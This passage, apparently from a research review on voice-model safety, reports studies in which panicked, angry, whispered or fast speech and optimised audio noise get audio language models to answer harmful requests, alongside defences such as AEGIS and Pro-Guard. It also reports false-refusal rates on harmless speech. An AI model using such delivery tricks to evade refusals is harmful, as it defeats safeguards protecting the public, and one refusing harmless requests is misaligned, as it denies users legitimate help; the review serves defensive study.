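Qian and Li also used a different, male voice for the commanding delivery, because the text-to-speech system could not make the original voice deep enough. The main result holds without the commanding recordings. 40 of the 95 requests still succeeded at least once, and the panicked, angry, fast and whispered recordings all used the same voice as the neutral ones.

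Finding out which part of the delivery matters is harder, because pitch, loudness and pace vary together. A panicked voice is higher and faster than a neutral one, its pitch varies more, and it is loud in different places. Setting the recordings to the same overall loudness removes only one of these differences. The fast delivery comes closest to isolating one feature, since it mainly changed the pace. Its 32 successes suggest that pace alone can have a large effect on Qwen2-Audio, although other studies contradict this.

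### Panic in human voices

Qian and Li coached three people to sound panicked or commanding, then had them record the same 20 prompts. The panicked prompts succeeded in 25 of 60 recordings (41.7%) and the commanding ones in 19 of 60 (31.7%). Both rates are close to those for synthetic speech on Qwen2-Audio, which is probably the model they tested here, though they do not name it.

They report no neutral human recordings, so it is unclear how much panic raised the success rate. The 20 prompts might often have succeeded in a calm human voice too. JALMBench makes this less likely, since Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to only 7.2% of that benchmark's requests in human voices, but JALMBench used different requests and a different judge. The 60 recordings are also less informative than 60 separate requests would be, because a prompt that works for one speaker will tend to work for the other two.

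The human recordings show that a request in a strongly marked tone can succeed without synthetic speech. This is consistent with delivery causing the effect. To confirm it, researchers would need to record the same people speaking in neutral and panicked tones, and find a gap between the two about as large as the one in synthetic speech.

*Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did include plain human speech, in a small test where people recorded 20 prompts in both a plain and an authoritative voice. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 9 of the plain recordings and 11 of the authoritative ones, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so for 12 and 14. The direction matches PJ-Break, but a difference of two prompts per model could easily be chance. The prompts wrapped the harmful request in a story designed to get past refusals, which explains why even the plain recordings got harmful answers so often.

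### Six emotions at different intensities

Feng, Liu and colleagues published a larger test, *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, in October 2025, before PJ-Break. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection of text prompts, and synthesized each in a neutral voice and in five emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness), each at low, medium and high intensity. This made 8,320 recordings, with the speaker's characteristics held constant. They resynthesized any emotional recording unless at least three people agreed on its emotion and intensity.

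The researchers tested ten models and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer followed the request and contained harmful information. The table gives the percentage of answers that did both, averaged over the three intensities for each emotion.

| Model | Neutral | Angry | Disgusted | Fearful | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
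| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| SALMONN 7B | 34.2 | 22.3 | 28.1 | 21.7 | 32.2 | 30.2 |
| SALMONN 13B | 72.9 | 70.8 | 81.0 | 72.9 | 71.2 | 72.6 |
| Typhoon-audio | 64.0 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| SpeechGPT | 17.5 | 12.8 | 14.9 | 14.4 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.1 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

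Emotion barely affected the average rate across the ten models, which was 19.9% for neutral speech and ranged from 18.9% (fear) to 20.8% (disgust) for emotional speech. It had larger effects on some individual models. Anger more than doubled the rate for MiniCPM-o-2.6 and raised Typhoon-audio's by about eight points, but it lowered SALMONN 7B's by twelve points. No emotion made every model less safe. Feng and colleagues conclude that each model has its own weaknesses, although in the safest models the differences came from only a few requests.

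They also report that medium-intensity emotion often poses the greatest risk. For each model, they took the emotion with the highest rate of harmful answers and compared its three intensities. Medium intensity had the highest rate in five of the ten models. Low and high intensity were each worst in two, and one model had the same rate at all three.

Most of the peaks at medium intensity are also small. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 18 of 520 sad requests at medium intensity and 13 at high intensity, and DeSTA2.5-Audio's peak for fear depends on a single request. The two largest differences do not fit the pattern of a peak at medium intensity. MiniCPM-o-2.6 gave harmful answers to 3.7% of angry requests at medium intensity and 16.9% at high intensity, and SALMONN 13B was safest at medium intensity. The evidence supports the weaker claim that stronger emotion does not reliably make a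 model less safe.

### Conflicting results for the same model

The two studies report very different results for Qwen2-Audio. An angry tone led to harmful answers 36.8% of the time in PJ-Break and 1.2% of the time in the emotion study. A panicked tone did so 40.0% of the time in PJ-Break, and a fearful tone, its nearest equivalent in the emotion study, did so 1.5% of the time.

A difference in intensity cannot easily explain this. Feng and colleagues' 1.5% rate for fear is 23 harmful answers in 1,560 recordings. Even if all 23 came from the 520 most intense recordings, the rate at high intensity would be only 4.4%. For intensity to explain the gap, the panicked voice in PJ-Break would have to be far more extreme than speech that several people agreed was highly fearful.

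Stricter judging does not explain it either, since PJ-Break appears to have the stricter rules. It reports rates of 5.1% to 7.2% for plain requests to SALMONN, while JALMBench, the emotion study and Jailbreak-AudioBench all found rates above 30% for that model with ordinary synthetic speech. Strict rules should have made PJ-Break's 40% for panic harder to reach. The studies also used different text-to-speech systems and some different requests, and Feng and colleagues sent a written instruction with each recording. Any of these differences might matter, but nobody has tested them separately.

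Cheng and colleagues got results for Qwen2-Audio that are closer to those of the emotion study. They altered thousands of requests in 20 ways, including changing pitch, speed and emphasis and adding laughter or screams. No single alteration raised Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate by more than about one percentage point, and most lowered it. Faster speech added 1.1 points, compared with 29 in PJ-Break. SALMONN was much more sensitive. Faster speech raised the smaller version's rate by 14 points and lowered the larger version's by 23. No alteration raised GPT-4o-Audio's rate by more than 1.7 points.

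*StyleBreak* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an effect of intermediate size. Changing only the emotion in the voice raised the attack success rate by 9.1% on average across four open models, including Qwen2-Audio. Ultravox was the most sensitive, and its rate rose roughly five- to sevenfold. Older-sounding voices also succeeded more often than childlike ones, and male voices more often than female ones. Li and colleagues used the same text-to-speech system as Feng and colleagues and also took their requests from AdvBench, so the synthesizer alone does not determine whether a study finds an effect.

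Commercial models seem less sensitive to tone when the harmful request is direct. When Yu and colleagues made such requests in an urgent voice instead of a neutral one, the success rate rose from 1.0% to 1.6% for GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, only a few more requests out of 300. In the ten-model comparison that tested VoiceShield, varying the delivery was the most successful attack, but it used several attempts per request.

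Newer models have been studied less, and the most relevant evidence concerns false refusals. Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *AOR-Bench*, tested requests that sound harmful unless the listener considers background noises, such as those of an emergency. With the words and background fixed, Qwen3-Omni wrongly refused 49.8% of requests in a neutral voice, 45.5% in a fearful one and 44.5% in a happy one. Gemini 2.5 wrongly refused 65.8%, 67.3% and 68.5% respectively, so emotion reduced false refusals in Qwen3-Omni but increased them in Gemini 2.5. Faster speech increased refusals in Gemini 2.5 and reduced them in MiMo-V2-Omni. Yang and colleagues found no consistent pattern. If emotion generally weakened refusals, as in PJ-Break, false refusals should have fallen clearly in both Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 2.5.

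PJ-Break's rates of 30% to 40% are therefore an outlier for Qwen2-Audio. They may reflect a real effect of those particular recordings, much as two of Google's voices doubled the same model's rate in JALMBench. But others cannot check this, because Qian and Li have withheld their recordings and code, which could help people attack models. Until someone repeats the test, those rates should not serve as an estimate for voice models in general. Qian and Li also warn against treating Qwen2-Audio as representative.

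### Why delivery might weaken refusals

Qian and Li suggest that emotionally intense speech may be rare in safety training. If a model learns to refuse mainly from text and calm speech, an unusual delivery could produce internal signals that training never connected with refusal. This domain shift would explain why whispers, commands and rapid speech all worked, since they have little in common except that they are not ordinary calm speech. The emotion study fits this explanation less well, because its angry and fearful recordings should also have been unusual for Qwen2-Audio. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by adding emotional examples to a model's safety training and checking whether the gap closes.

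Another possibility is that the model treats apparent distress as an emergency and puts helping ahead of refusing. In PJ-Break, requests about self-harm succeeded most often (10 of 15) and those about hate speech least often (4 of 14). Qian and Li consider this consistent with a response to a crisis. But these counts combine all six deliveries, so they do not show that panic was especially effective for self-harm. Whispering and commanding also do not obviously signal distress.

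Studies of how models use vocal emotion also give reason to doubt that they would abandon a refusal out of concern for the speaker. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tested four open voice models on recordings with the same words but different emotion or intonation. The models usually kept this information internally but used only part of it in their answers. *ParaBridge* (2026) found that Qwen3-Omni, without extra training, largely ignored safety-relevant cues such as a child's voice and responded to the words. However, Peng and Nuchged could shift the models' answers by strengthening the internal signal for an emotion, so a strong enough signal might affect refusals even in a model that rarely mentions what it hears.

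Recognition errors are a third possible explanation. Panicked or rapid speech is harder to understand, and a model that misses the word that makes a request dangerous may not refuse. Qian and Li removed requests with poor transcripts, but they acknowledge that the voice model may still mishear recordings that a separate speech recogniser transcribed correctly. Still, a model that misses the dangerous word should usually give a harmless answer, which PJ-Break would not count as a success. Such errors could explain some successes, but probably not a rise from 4 to 38.

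Recognition errors can also hide an effect or make a model look safer. In the emotion study, an angry tone raised the share of SALMONN 7B's answers without a refusal from 82.7% to 91.3%, but the share of harmful answers fell from 34.2% to 22.3%, perhaps because the model recognized less of the speech.

Earlier research on text models found that refusal corresponds to a particular direction in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. Qian and Li found such a direction in Qwen2-Audio and measured how far the activations pointed along it for each style of speech. Neutral speech scored +0.42, fast speech −0.18, commanding speech −0.24 and panicked speech −0.31. When they replaced one small component's activations with its activations on harmless inputs, the model gave fewer harmful answers. A random replacement changed little.

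These measurements suggest that the altered deliveries weaken the internal state that normally leads to refusal. The reason is unclear, because unfamiliar speech, apparent distress and misheard words could each have that effect. Qian and Li treat the measurements, which come from a single model, as exploratory.

### A pilot defence

Qian and Li also tried a defence called Pro-Guard, which checks the words, detects unusual delivery and looks for signs of risk in the model's response. On Qwen2-Audio, it reduced the six-attempt attack success rate from 46.3% to 3.2%, with false refusals on 2.0% of 500 harmless emotional utterances. With a simpler version that does not need the model's internal scores, the attack success rate was 6.3% and the false refusal rate was 2.8%. When attackers adapted to the defence, their success rate rose above 10%.

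These results are early, and the simpler version of the defence uses Llama Guard 3, which was also one of the three judges. It may therefore have blocked the answers that this judge was likely to count as harmful. Even so, when Qian and Li removed each part of Pro-Guard in turn, removing the check of the words weakened the defence more than removing any other part, including the detector for unusual delivery. Panicked and hurried speech had weakened the model's own refusals, but a filter could still check the words.

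## Why a model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it

A voice model inherits refusal behaviour from its text-trained language model. This behaviour carries over to speech almost completely in some models and largely fails in others. A model that answers a harmful request may still have recognised the harm. Researchers can often distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones from the model's internal activations, even when it answers both.

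### How well refusals carry over to speech

In JALMBench, switching from typed to spoken requests barely changed Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate but raised LLaMA-Omni's from 9.6% to 58.9%. Both models use the Whisper-large-v3 speech encoder, so the encoder alone cannot explain the difference. Their language models, adapters and training all differ.

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, each of which updates the activations from the layer below. Peng and colleagues used t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a flat map, to plot the final-layer activations for harmless requests, harmful requests and harmful requests with persuasive wording, each in typed and spoken form. In Qwen2-Audio, the different kinds of spoken request formed separate groups. In LLaMA-Omni, the typed requests were well separated, but the spoken ones all formed a single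 cluster.

In the plots, LLaMA-Omni appears to lose the distinction between harmful and harmless requests when they are spoken. But the plots show the final layer, which also determines the model's next word. If the model is about to answer every spoken request, harmful and harmless ones may look alike in that layer even if earlier layers distinguished them. The plots may therefore reflect the model's failure to refuse rather than the cause of that failure.

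In a third model, the token-based GLM-4-Voice, typed and spoken requests overlapped on the map. Peng and colleagues conclude that combining tokens with training on mixed speech and text is the most promising way to make voice models safe. The attack success rates they report for the ten open models are inconclusive on this point.

| Model | Form of speech input | Typed | Spoken | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
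| SpeechGPT | Tokens | 29.8 | 20.7 | −9.1 |
| Spirit LM | Tokens | 56.1 | 27.2 | −28.9 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Tokens | 18.7 | 19.5 or 26.4 | +0.8 or +7.7 |
| SALMONN | Continuous | 38.2 | 38.6 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous | 6.9 | 7.3 | +0.4 |
| VITA-1.5 | Continuous | 12.6 | 14.6 | +2.0 |
| DiVA | Continuous | 5.3 | 7.7 | +2.4 |
| Freeze-Omni | Continuous | 9.8 | 13.0 | +3.2 |
| VITA-1.0 | Continuous | 12.6 | 41.5 | +28.9 |
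| LLaMA-Omni | Continuous | 9.6 | 58.9 | +49.3 |

Only three of these models use tokens, and two of them, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, probably had lower rates for speech only because they understood it poorly. The third, GLM-4-Voice, has a larger gap than five of the seven models with continuous features, if the higher of its two reported spoken rates is right. Even a small gap in one model could come from its training rather than its tokens. A fair test would train the same language model twice on the same data, once with tokens and once with continuous features.

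Newer models seem to have less trouble refusing plain harmful requests in speech. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared matched text and speech in English and Chinese, and found that leading models refused harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. Other safeguards carried over less well, and the models often protected secrets such as account numbers less reliably when the request was spoken.

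### Where refusal happens inside a voice model

If refusal comes from the language model, it should depend on the same layers for speech as for text. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested this in five open models, using 588 harmful requests in synthetic speech, each paired with a harmless one on the same subject. At each layer tested, they took the average difference between the activations for harmful and harmless requests as a direction. They then removed that direction from one layer at a time and measured the change in the model's first word, using a score that rises as the model favours openings such as "I'm sorry" over openings such as "Sure".

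In Qwen2.5-Omni, the average score for harmful requests was 6.85. Removing the direction at layer 16 of 28 lowered the score by 7.10, to slightly below zero. Removing the corresponding direction at the point where audio enters the language model lowered it by only 0.013. A direction that Foo and Lee computed from typed requests alone had 99% of the effect on spoken ones, so this model seems to use largely the same internal features to refuse speech and text. The other four models also depended most on middle or late layers.

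Part of the effect may come from phrasing, because Foo and Lee generated their harmless requests from templates. When they used more natural harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank to 1.79, still far larger than at layer 8 (0.03). The first word also does not always predict the full answer. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5-Audio's.

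Refusals that a model inherits from text can be fragile. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) further trained three voice models on harmless spoken questions, as a company might when adapting a model to its customers, but left the speech encoders unchanged. In the worst case, Kimi-Audio's attack success rate rose from 4.6% to 87.1%. The result depended heavily on the training data. A random selection of the same size gave a rate of 5.4%, and adding café noise to the most damaging selection reduced its rate to 1.0%.

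Whether spoken or typed training questions did more harm depended on the model. With Audio Flamingo 3, training on spoken questions raised the rate from 7.7% to 20.2%, while training on typed versions of the same questions lowered it to 2.1%. With Qwen2.5-Omni, the typed versions did more harm than the spoken ones (16.4% against 9.4%). Roh and colleagues attribute this difference to the adapters. They think Audio Flamingo 3's adapter puts speech in a region far from where the language model learned to refuse, whereas Qwen2.5-Omni keeps speech and text close together.

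Roh and colleagues conclude that the retrained models still detect harm but no longer refuse. They found that activity along a refusal direction collapsed in the late layers, although the direction for Qwen2.5-Omni is uncertain because it rests on a single harmful request that the original model had answered. The encoders were unchanged, so the same information still reached the language model, but this doesn't establish that the language model could still interpret it. There is better evidence that the models could still refuse, because adding a written safety instruction cut the attack success rate below 1% in all three. But they report this test only for harmful requests, so the instruction may have made the models refuse harmless ones too.

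### Risk information without refusal

In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in successful jailbreaks of six open models. They collected harmful spoken requests that had received unsafe answers and harmless ones that had received safe answers. For each layer, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to distinguish the two groups using the activations at the end of the request. They tested each probe on requests that were not in its training data. The probes were more accurate in the middle and late layers than in the early ones.

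Liao and colleagues also measured how close each layer was to producing a refusal. They converted each layer's activations into probabilities for the next word, added up the probabilities of words that typically begin a refusal, and averaged the result over the whole answer. This figure stayed near zero, even in the late layers. They call the mismatch the risk-to-refusal gap.

The low refusal figure is unsurprising, since the researchers had chosen requests that the models answered. The probe results are more interesting, but a probe can exploit any consistent difference between two groups. Some of the jailbreaks used several speakers or other languages, and a probe could detect those features instead of harm. Information can also be present without affecting the answer. In Foo and Lee's study, layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, yet removing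 the direction there had about one-seventieth of the effect it had at layer 16. The probes therefore show that the model contains information related to harm, but not that it recognises the harm and uses that judgement.

They also do not explain why the information fails to produce a refusal. *HARC* (2026), a study of text models, offers a partial answer. It reports that harmfulness and refusal are separate internal signals. One well-known attack suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, which matches the pattern that Liao and colleagues describe. A second attack suppressed the harmfulness signal instead, and a third suppressed both. With the first two, the refusal signal returned strongly after the model had begun its answer, too late to stop it. Qian and Li's finding that panicked speech weakens the refusal signal in Qwen2-Audio would fit this account, but it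 does not show what happened to the harmfulness signal.

### Turning the risk signal into a refusal

AEGIS, the defence that Liao and colleagues built on this finding, leaves the original model unchanged and adds two small components. The first is a risk gate, a small network that reads the activations in one middle layer and gives the request a risk score between 0 and 1. Liao and colleagues used the probes to choose the layer for each model. The second is a set of adapters in later layers, which push the activations towards a refusal:

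$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha \, g \, B(A(h))$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations in a late layer, $g$ is the risk score, $A$ and $B$ are small learned matrices that determine the direction of the push, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. If the risk score is below a threshold, the adapters stay off and the model answers as usual. If it is above, the system increases $\alpha$ step by step until the model meets a set criterion for refusing.

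Liao and colleagues tested AEGIS on three collections of audio jailbreaks, including altered recordings, conversations between several speakers, and JALMBench's requests in different languages, accents and voices. When the training data included examples from the same collection as the test, the average share of unsafe answers across the six models fell from 17.9% to 0.4%. With the tested collection left out of training, the average was 2.6%, which is a better guide to performance against unfamiliar attacks. Some models did much worse than this average. Voxtral Small still gave unsafe answers to 10.3% of the requests in one collection and 13.2% in another, down from 18.9% and 22.8%.

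False refusals increased as a result. Liao and colleagues measured these with a spoken version of XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The table shows each model's false refusal rate in percent.

| Model | Without AEGIS | With AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.8 | 21.2 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| VITA-1.5 | 12.0 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 36.8 | 46.1 |
| Ultravox v0.5 | 26.8 | 34.3 |
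| Voxtral Small | 3.2 | 10.9 |
| Average | 16.9 | 23.2 |

The false refusal rate nearly doubled for Gemma 4 and more than tripled for Voxtral Small, although Liao and colleagues call the increase marginal. The risk gate prevents a much larger increase. When they removed it from Qwen2-Audio's defence and left the adapters on for every request, false refusals rose by 21.9 percentage points, compared with 5.3 with the gate.

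AEGIS was not tested against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker might look for recordings that convey the request while keeping the risk score low. Qian and Li's Pro-Guard did worse against attackers who adapted to it, so a determined attacker might do better against AEGIS than the reported 0.4%. AEGIS also needs access to a model's activations, so a company can add it to its own model, but a customer who uses that model only through an online service cannot.

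The false refusal test used only synthetic speech, and at least part of the harmless training data was synthetic too. If the gate has learned to associate some feature of synthetic voices with safety or risk, its error rates could be different for human callers. Liao and colleagues did not compare synthetic and human voices.

### Replacing activations that an attack has changed

Activation patching is a more direct intervention. Researchers run a model on two versions of an input, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes. They mostly use this to find which parts of a model cause a behaviour, but *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) used it as a defence.

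Researchers first attacked Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni with optimised noise. An attacker with full access to a model can calculate which tiny changes to a recording make a harmful answer more likely, and repeat the calculation until the model complies. The researchers added this noise to harmful requests in three synthetic voices. The attack worked 79.5% of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 91.7% on LLaMA-Omni, while random noise of limited strength never worked.

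To defend against attacks that use optimised noise, Djanibekov and colleagues identified the neurons whose activations the noise changed most. They replaced those activations with the ones the same neurons produced for a clean version of the recording. Patching these neurons in Qwen2-Audio's language model stopped nearly all the attacks. With 5% of the neurons there patched, the model scored 6.80 out of 10 for useful answers on ordinary audio tasks, almost the same as its 6.77 without any defence. Removing noise from the recording stopped 99.2% of attacks but lowered the usefulness score to 6.28.

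The test conditions favoured patching. In the safety tests, Djanibekov and colleagues took the replacement activations from the original clean recording, which a real defender would not have. They approximated that recording with a noise-removal program only when measuring usefulness, so the safety and usefulness results do not describe a single working system. Their automatic check could also count a meaningless answer as safe. The attacker had full access to the model but optimised the noise against the undefended version.

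SPIRIT offers little protection against ordinary synthetic speech. Its patching undoes the changes that noise causes in the model's activations, but a plain text-to-speech request contains no such noise, so its clean version is the same harmful request. A defender might try patching a request spoken in a panicked voice with activations from a neutral reading of the same words, but Djanibekov and colleagues did not test this.

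Their results for plain speech also conflict with JALMBench's. Without optimised noise, their synthetic requests never succeeded with LLaMA-Omni, whereas 58.9% of JALMBench's did. They probably got the lower figure because they counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the particular agreeing reply that the noise was meant to produce. Foo and Lee dropped LLaMA-Omni from their study because it refused almost none of their harmful spoken requests, which supports the higher figure.

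### How often voice models refuse harmless speech

Stronger refusals are useful only if a model can tell when to apply them. AOR-Bench, from June 2026, tests this with speech that sounds harmful on its own but is harmless given the background. Yang and colleagues paired each of 50 background scenes with ten synthetic utterances, then varied the voice to produce 3,000 recordings. People who checked a sample judged 92.0% of the utterances harmful on their own and 95.3% harmless with the background.

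The 12 models wrongly refused between 17.8% (Qwen2-Audio) and 66.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) of the 500 basic recordings, averaging about 37%. These rates do not apply to ordinary conversation, because every recording contains words that sound harmful. They also depend on the test. Qwen2-Audio had the lowest rate here but the highest of the six models that Liao and colleagues tested on XSTest.

The background seems to have almost no effect on whether some models refuse. Yang and colleagues' combined scores imply that GPT-Audio refused about 42% of the utterances without the background and 43% with it. Qwen2-Audio refused about 83% without it and 18% with it, though background noise may also have made the words harder to understand. When Yang and colleagues added a written description of the background, false refusals fell in every model. As with the risk information in AEGIS, the audio can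 contain information relevant to the decision that doesn't affect whether the model refuses.

Reducing false refusals can also reduce justified ones. Yang and colleagues shifted the activations of three open models away from refusal, which lowered false refusals but also made the models refuse harmful speech less often. Asking models to reason about the whole scene before answering worked better on the harmless recordings and cut GPT-Audio's false refusals from 43% to 18%. Yang and colleagues report no matching figure for harmful speech.

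Changing the voice had smaller and less consistent effects than changing the model. False refusals fell from 49.8% to 41.8% in Qwen3-Omni and from 48.1% to 41.7% in MiMo-V2-Omni when the synthetic voice was female instead of male. Emotion and speed had no consistent effect. Yang and colleagues suggest that current models may not perceive fine details of a voice well enough to respond to them consistently, and that the effects of voice could become clearer as models improve.

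## Filters that read a transcript

In a transcript filter, speech recognition software turns the request into text, and a classifier judges that text to decide whether the system blocks the request or passes it on. The classifier never receives the sound, which avoids much of the uncertainty about how models respond to voices. If a person and a synthesizer produce the same transcript, the classifier gives the same verdict, unless it has some random element. A synthetic voice can therefore affect this kind of filter only through transcription errors.

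How much those errors matter depends on the voice model behind the filter. In a cascaded system, the filter and the language model can work from the same transcript, so a dangerous word that the recogniser misses reaches neither. But an end-to-end model may understand a word that the filter's recogniser got wrong.

The filter also adds a delay. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven transcription systems on streamed speech, and the final text typically arrived 0.3 to 0.8 seconds after the audio ended. A developer can hold back the model's answer until the filter has finished, or let the answer start and interrupt it if the filter flags the request.

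### Transcribing synthetic and human speech

The usual measure of transcription quality is the word error rate:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong words} + \text{missing words} + \text{extra words}}{\text{words in the correct text}}$$

Recognisers usually transcribe clear synthetic speech about as well as human speech, and sometimes much better. In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) took 507 Turkish sentences that volunteers had recorded on their own devices, had several synthesizers speak the same sentences, and ran both the human and synthetic speech through six recognisers. Some synthetic versions cloned the original speaker's voice or added the background noise and sound quality of the original recording. The table shows how far each synthetic version's average word error rate was above or below that of the human recordings.

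| Synthetic version | Difference from human speech (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| VoxCPM2, cloned voice | −10.2 |
| VoxCPM2, cloned voice with original recording conditions | −6.9 |
| XTTS, built-in voice | −5.7 |
| XTTS, built-in voice with original recording conditions | −1.8 |
| XTTS, cloned voice | +0.5 |
| XTTS, cloned voice with original recording conditions | +5.2 |
| The same, also matched to the speaker's pace | +13.5 |

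Much of the advantage of synthetic speech seems to come from its clean sound. Most of that advantage disappeared once the built-in XTTS voice had the noise and sound quality of the volunteers' recordings. The worst result came when the pace was matched, which may reflect a weakness in how XTTS changes speed.

A synthetic voice can be easier to transcribe on average and still be harder to transcribe for some sentences. With the built-in XTTS voice, the recogniser made an error on the synthetic version but not on the human one in 24% of the pairings of a sentence with a recogniser. A filter could therefore miss a particular harmful request when it is spoken in a synthetic voice.

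In English, the difference looks smaller. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) compared audiobook recordings of 500 sentences with synthetic versions. One recogniser missed 1.5% of the words from one synthesizer and 2.3% from another. The paper's figures imply that it missed about 2.0% of the same words in the human recordings. All three percentages exclude words that all three of the paper's recognisers missed in the human recording, which slightly favours the human speakers. *Speech-based Person Retrieval* (2026), which uses spoken descriptions of pedestrians, reports slightly more recognition errors on the described features in human speech than in synthetic speech, and attributes these errors to recording conditions and accents.

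An ordinary synthetic voice should therefore be no harder for a transcript filter to handle, and may even make harmful words easier to catch. But a recogniser trained on synthetic speech can make many more errors on human speech. Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have*, adapted a recogniser to telephone calls with banks. After training on 54 hours of real calls, it had a word error rate of 10.3% on other real calls. After the same training on synthetic versions of the calls, the rate was 36.7%, although a second stage of training reduced it to 20.2%. A developer who adapts a filter's recogniser with synthetic speech should test it on human callers.

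### Emotion, whispering and dialect

How something is spoken can cause far more transcription errors than whether the voice is human or synthetic. For *BERSting at the Screams*, Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) had 98 actors speak and shout a fixed set of phrases in seven emotions. One version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, had a word error rate of 22.3% for neutral speech, 26.0% for anger, 34.1% for fear and 39.1% for sadness. The rate was 37.4% for shouted speech and 23.3% for non-shouted speech.

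All these rates are high because the phrases were nonsense, which stops a recogniser from guessing words from context, and because some of the phones were in bags or in another room. The differences between emotions are more informative, since the actors used the same phrases for every emotion. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) reports word error rates of 12.3%, 17.3% and 34.8% for Whisper on three collections of emotional English speech, but those collections also differ in noise, recording setting and vocabulary.

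Synthetic emotional speech may be easier to transcribe. Qian and Li dropped only three of their 100 requests because of poor transcripts, so a transcript filter would have received nearly the right words for most of the requests that Qwen2-Audio did not refuse.

Transcription systems vary widely in how accurately they transcribe whispered speech. Mansoor and colleagues tested systems on recordings of 107 people reading the same passage normally and in a whisper. Every system did well on normal speech, with word error rates between 0.8% and 2.5%, but the rates for whispered speech ranged from 1.0% to 42.9%. For five of the eleven main systems, the error rate rose by less than one percentage point.

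The 42.9% rate came from a setup that ran a speech detector before Whisper, a small program that discarded any audio it classified as silence. Another setup that used Whisper but discarded no audio had a rate of 11.5%. Most of the errors in the first setup were missing words, which are a particular problem for a safety filter because a classifier may recognise a misspelled word but can't assess a sentence missing from the transcript.

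Dialects can be even harder to transcribe. The eleven systems had word error rates between 48.8% and 61.8% on Emirati Arabic, although some of these errors may only be differences in spelling, because Arabic dialects have no standard written form. Most systems stayed below 10% on Mandarin and the European languages in the test. Tuttösí and colleagues also cite earlier research that found strong biases in modern recognisers against regional and non-native accents.

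When Mansoor and colleagues joined an English clip to one in another language and selected only English, three systems' transcripts omitted the second language in 86% to 99% of recordings. Selecting both languages reduced this to between 33% and 46%. A filter that relies on such a transcript could check only half of what a bilingual caller said.

### How transcription errors weaken a filter

An invented example shows how transcription errors affect the filter as a whole. Suppose that a filter catches 95% of harmful requests when the decisive words survive transcription, and 40% when they do not, because the rest of the sentence sometimes reveals the harm. If the decisive words survive 98% of the time, the filter catches

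$$0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.40 = 0.939$$

or 93.9% of harmful requests. If they survive only 85% of the time, it catches 86.8%. The share of harmful requests that get through more than doubles, from about 6% to about 13%.

Transcription errors are concentrated on unusual words, so a recogniser with a 2% word error rate may get the decisive words in a request wrong more than 2% of the time. In the human recordings that Borodin and colleagues used, one recogniser missed 1.5% of common words but 32.9% of very rare ones (those that occur less than about once in three million words). The decisive word in a harmful request may be common, but it may also be the name of a drug or a chemical. If it were as hard to transcribe as those very rare words, the filter in the example would catch only about 77% of harmful requests.

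For 54% of the words that the first recogniser missed, at least one of the other two transcribed the word correctly from the same recording. A filter could therefore check several transcripts and block a request if any of them looked harmful, though this would probably also increase false refusals.

Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, measured how transcription errors affect a text classifier. They created 24,000 synthetic spoken dialogues, each with one unsafe turn at one of five severity levels, and had language models score the safety of each dialogue from 0 to 1. They defined sensitivity as the average drop in score from safe to unsafe dialogues at the severity level where that drop is smallest. Llama 3.1's sensitivity was 0.457 with the correct text, but fell to 0.282 with transcripts from a large version of Whisper and 0.288 with transcripts from a small one, although the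 word error rates on the unsafe turns were only 1.95% and 5.27%.

Ivry and Watanabe's explanation is that only a few words reveal the harm, so small transcription errors can remove the evidence. This is plausible but probably incomplete, because the smaller Whisper made more than twice as many errors on the unsafe turns without reducing sensitivity any further. The sensitivity measure also falls if transcription lowers the scores of safe dialogues. Another model, MiniCPM-o-4.5, became more sensitive with Whisper's transcripts than with the correct text. Results on clean text may not carry over, so a classifier should be tested on transcripts from the recogniser it will work with.

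### Filters on the reply

An output filter checks the text of the model's reply, or a transcript of it if the model produces only sound. It never processes the caller's speech, so the caller's voice matters only if it changes the reply.

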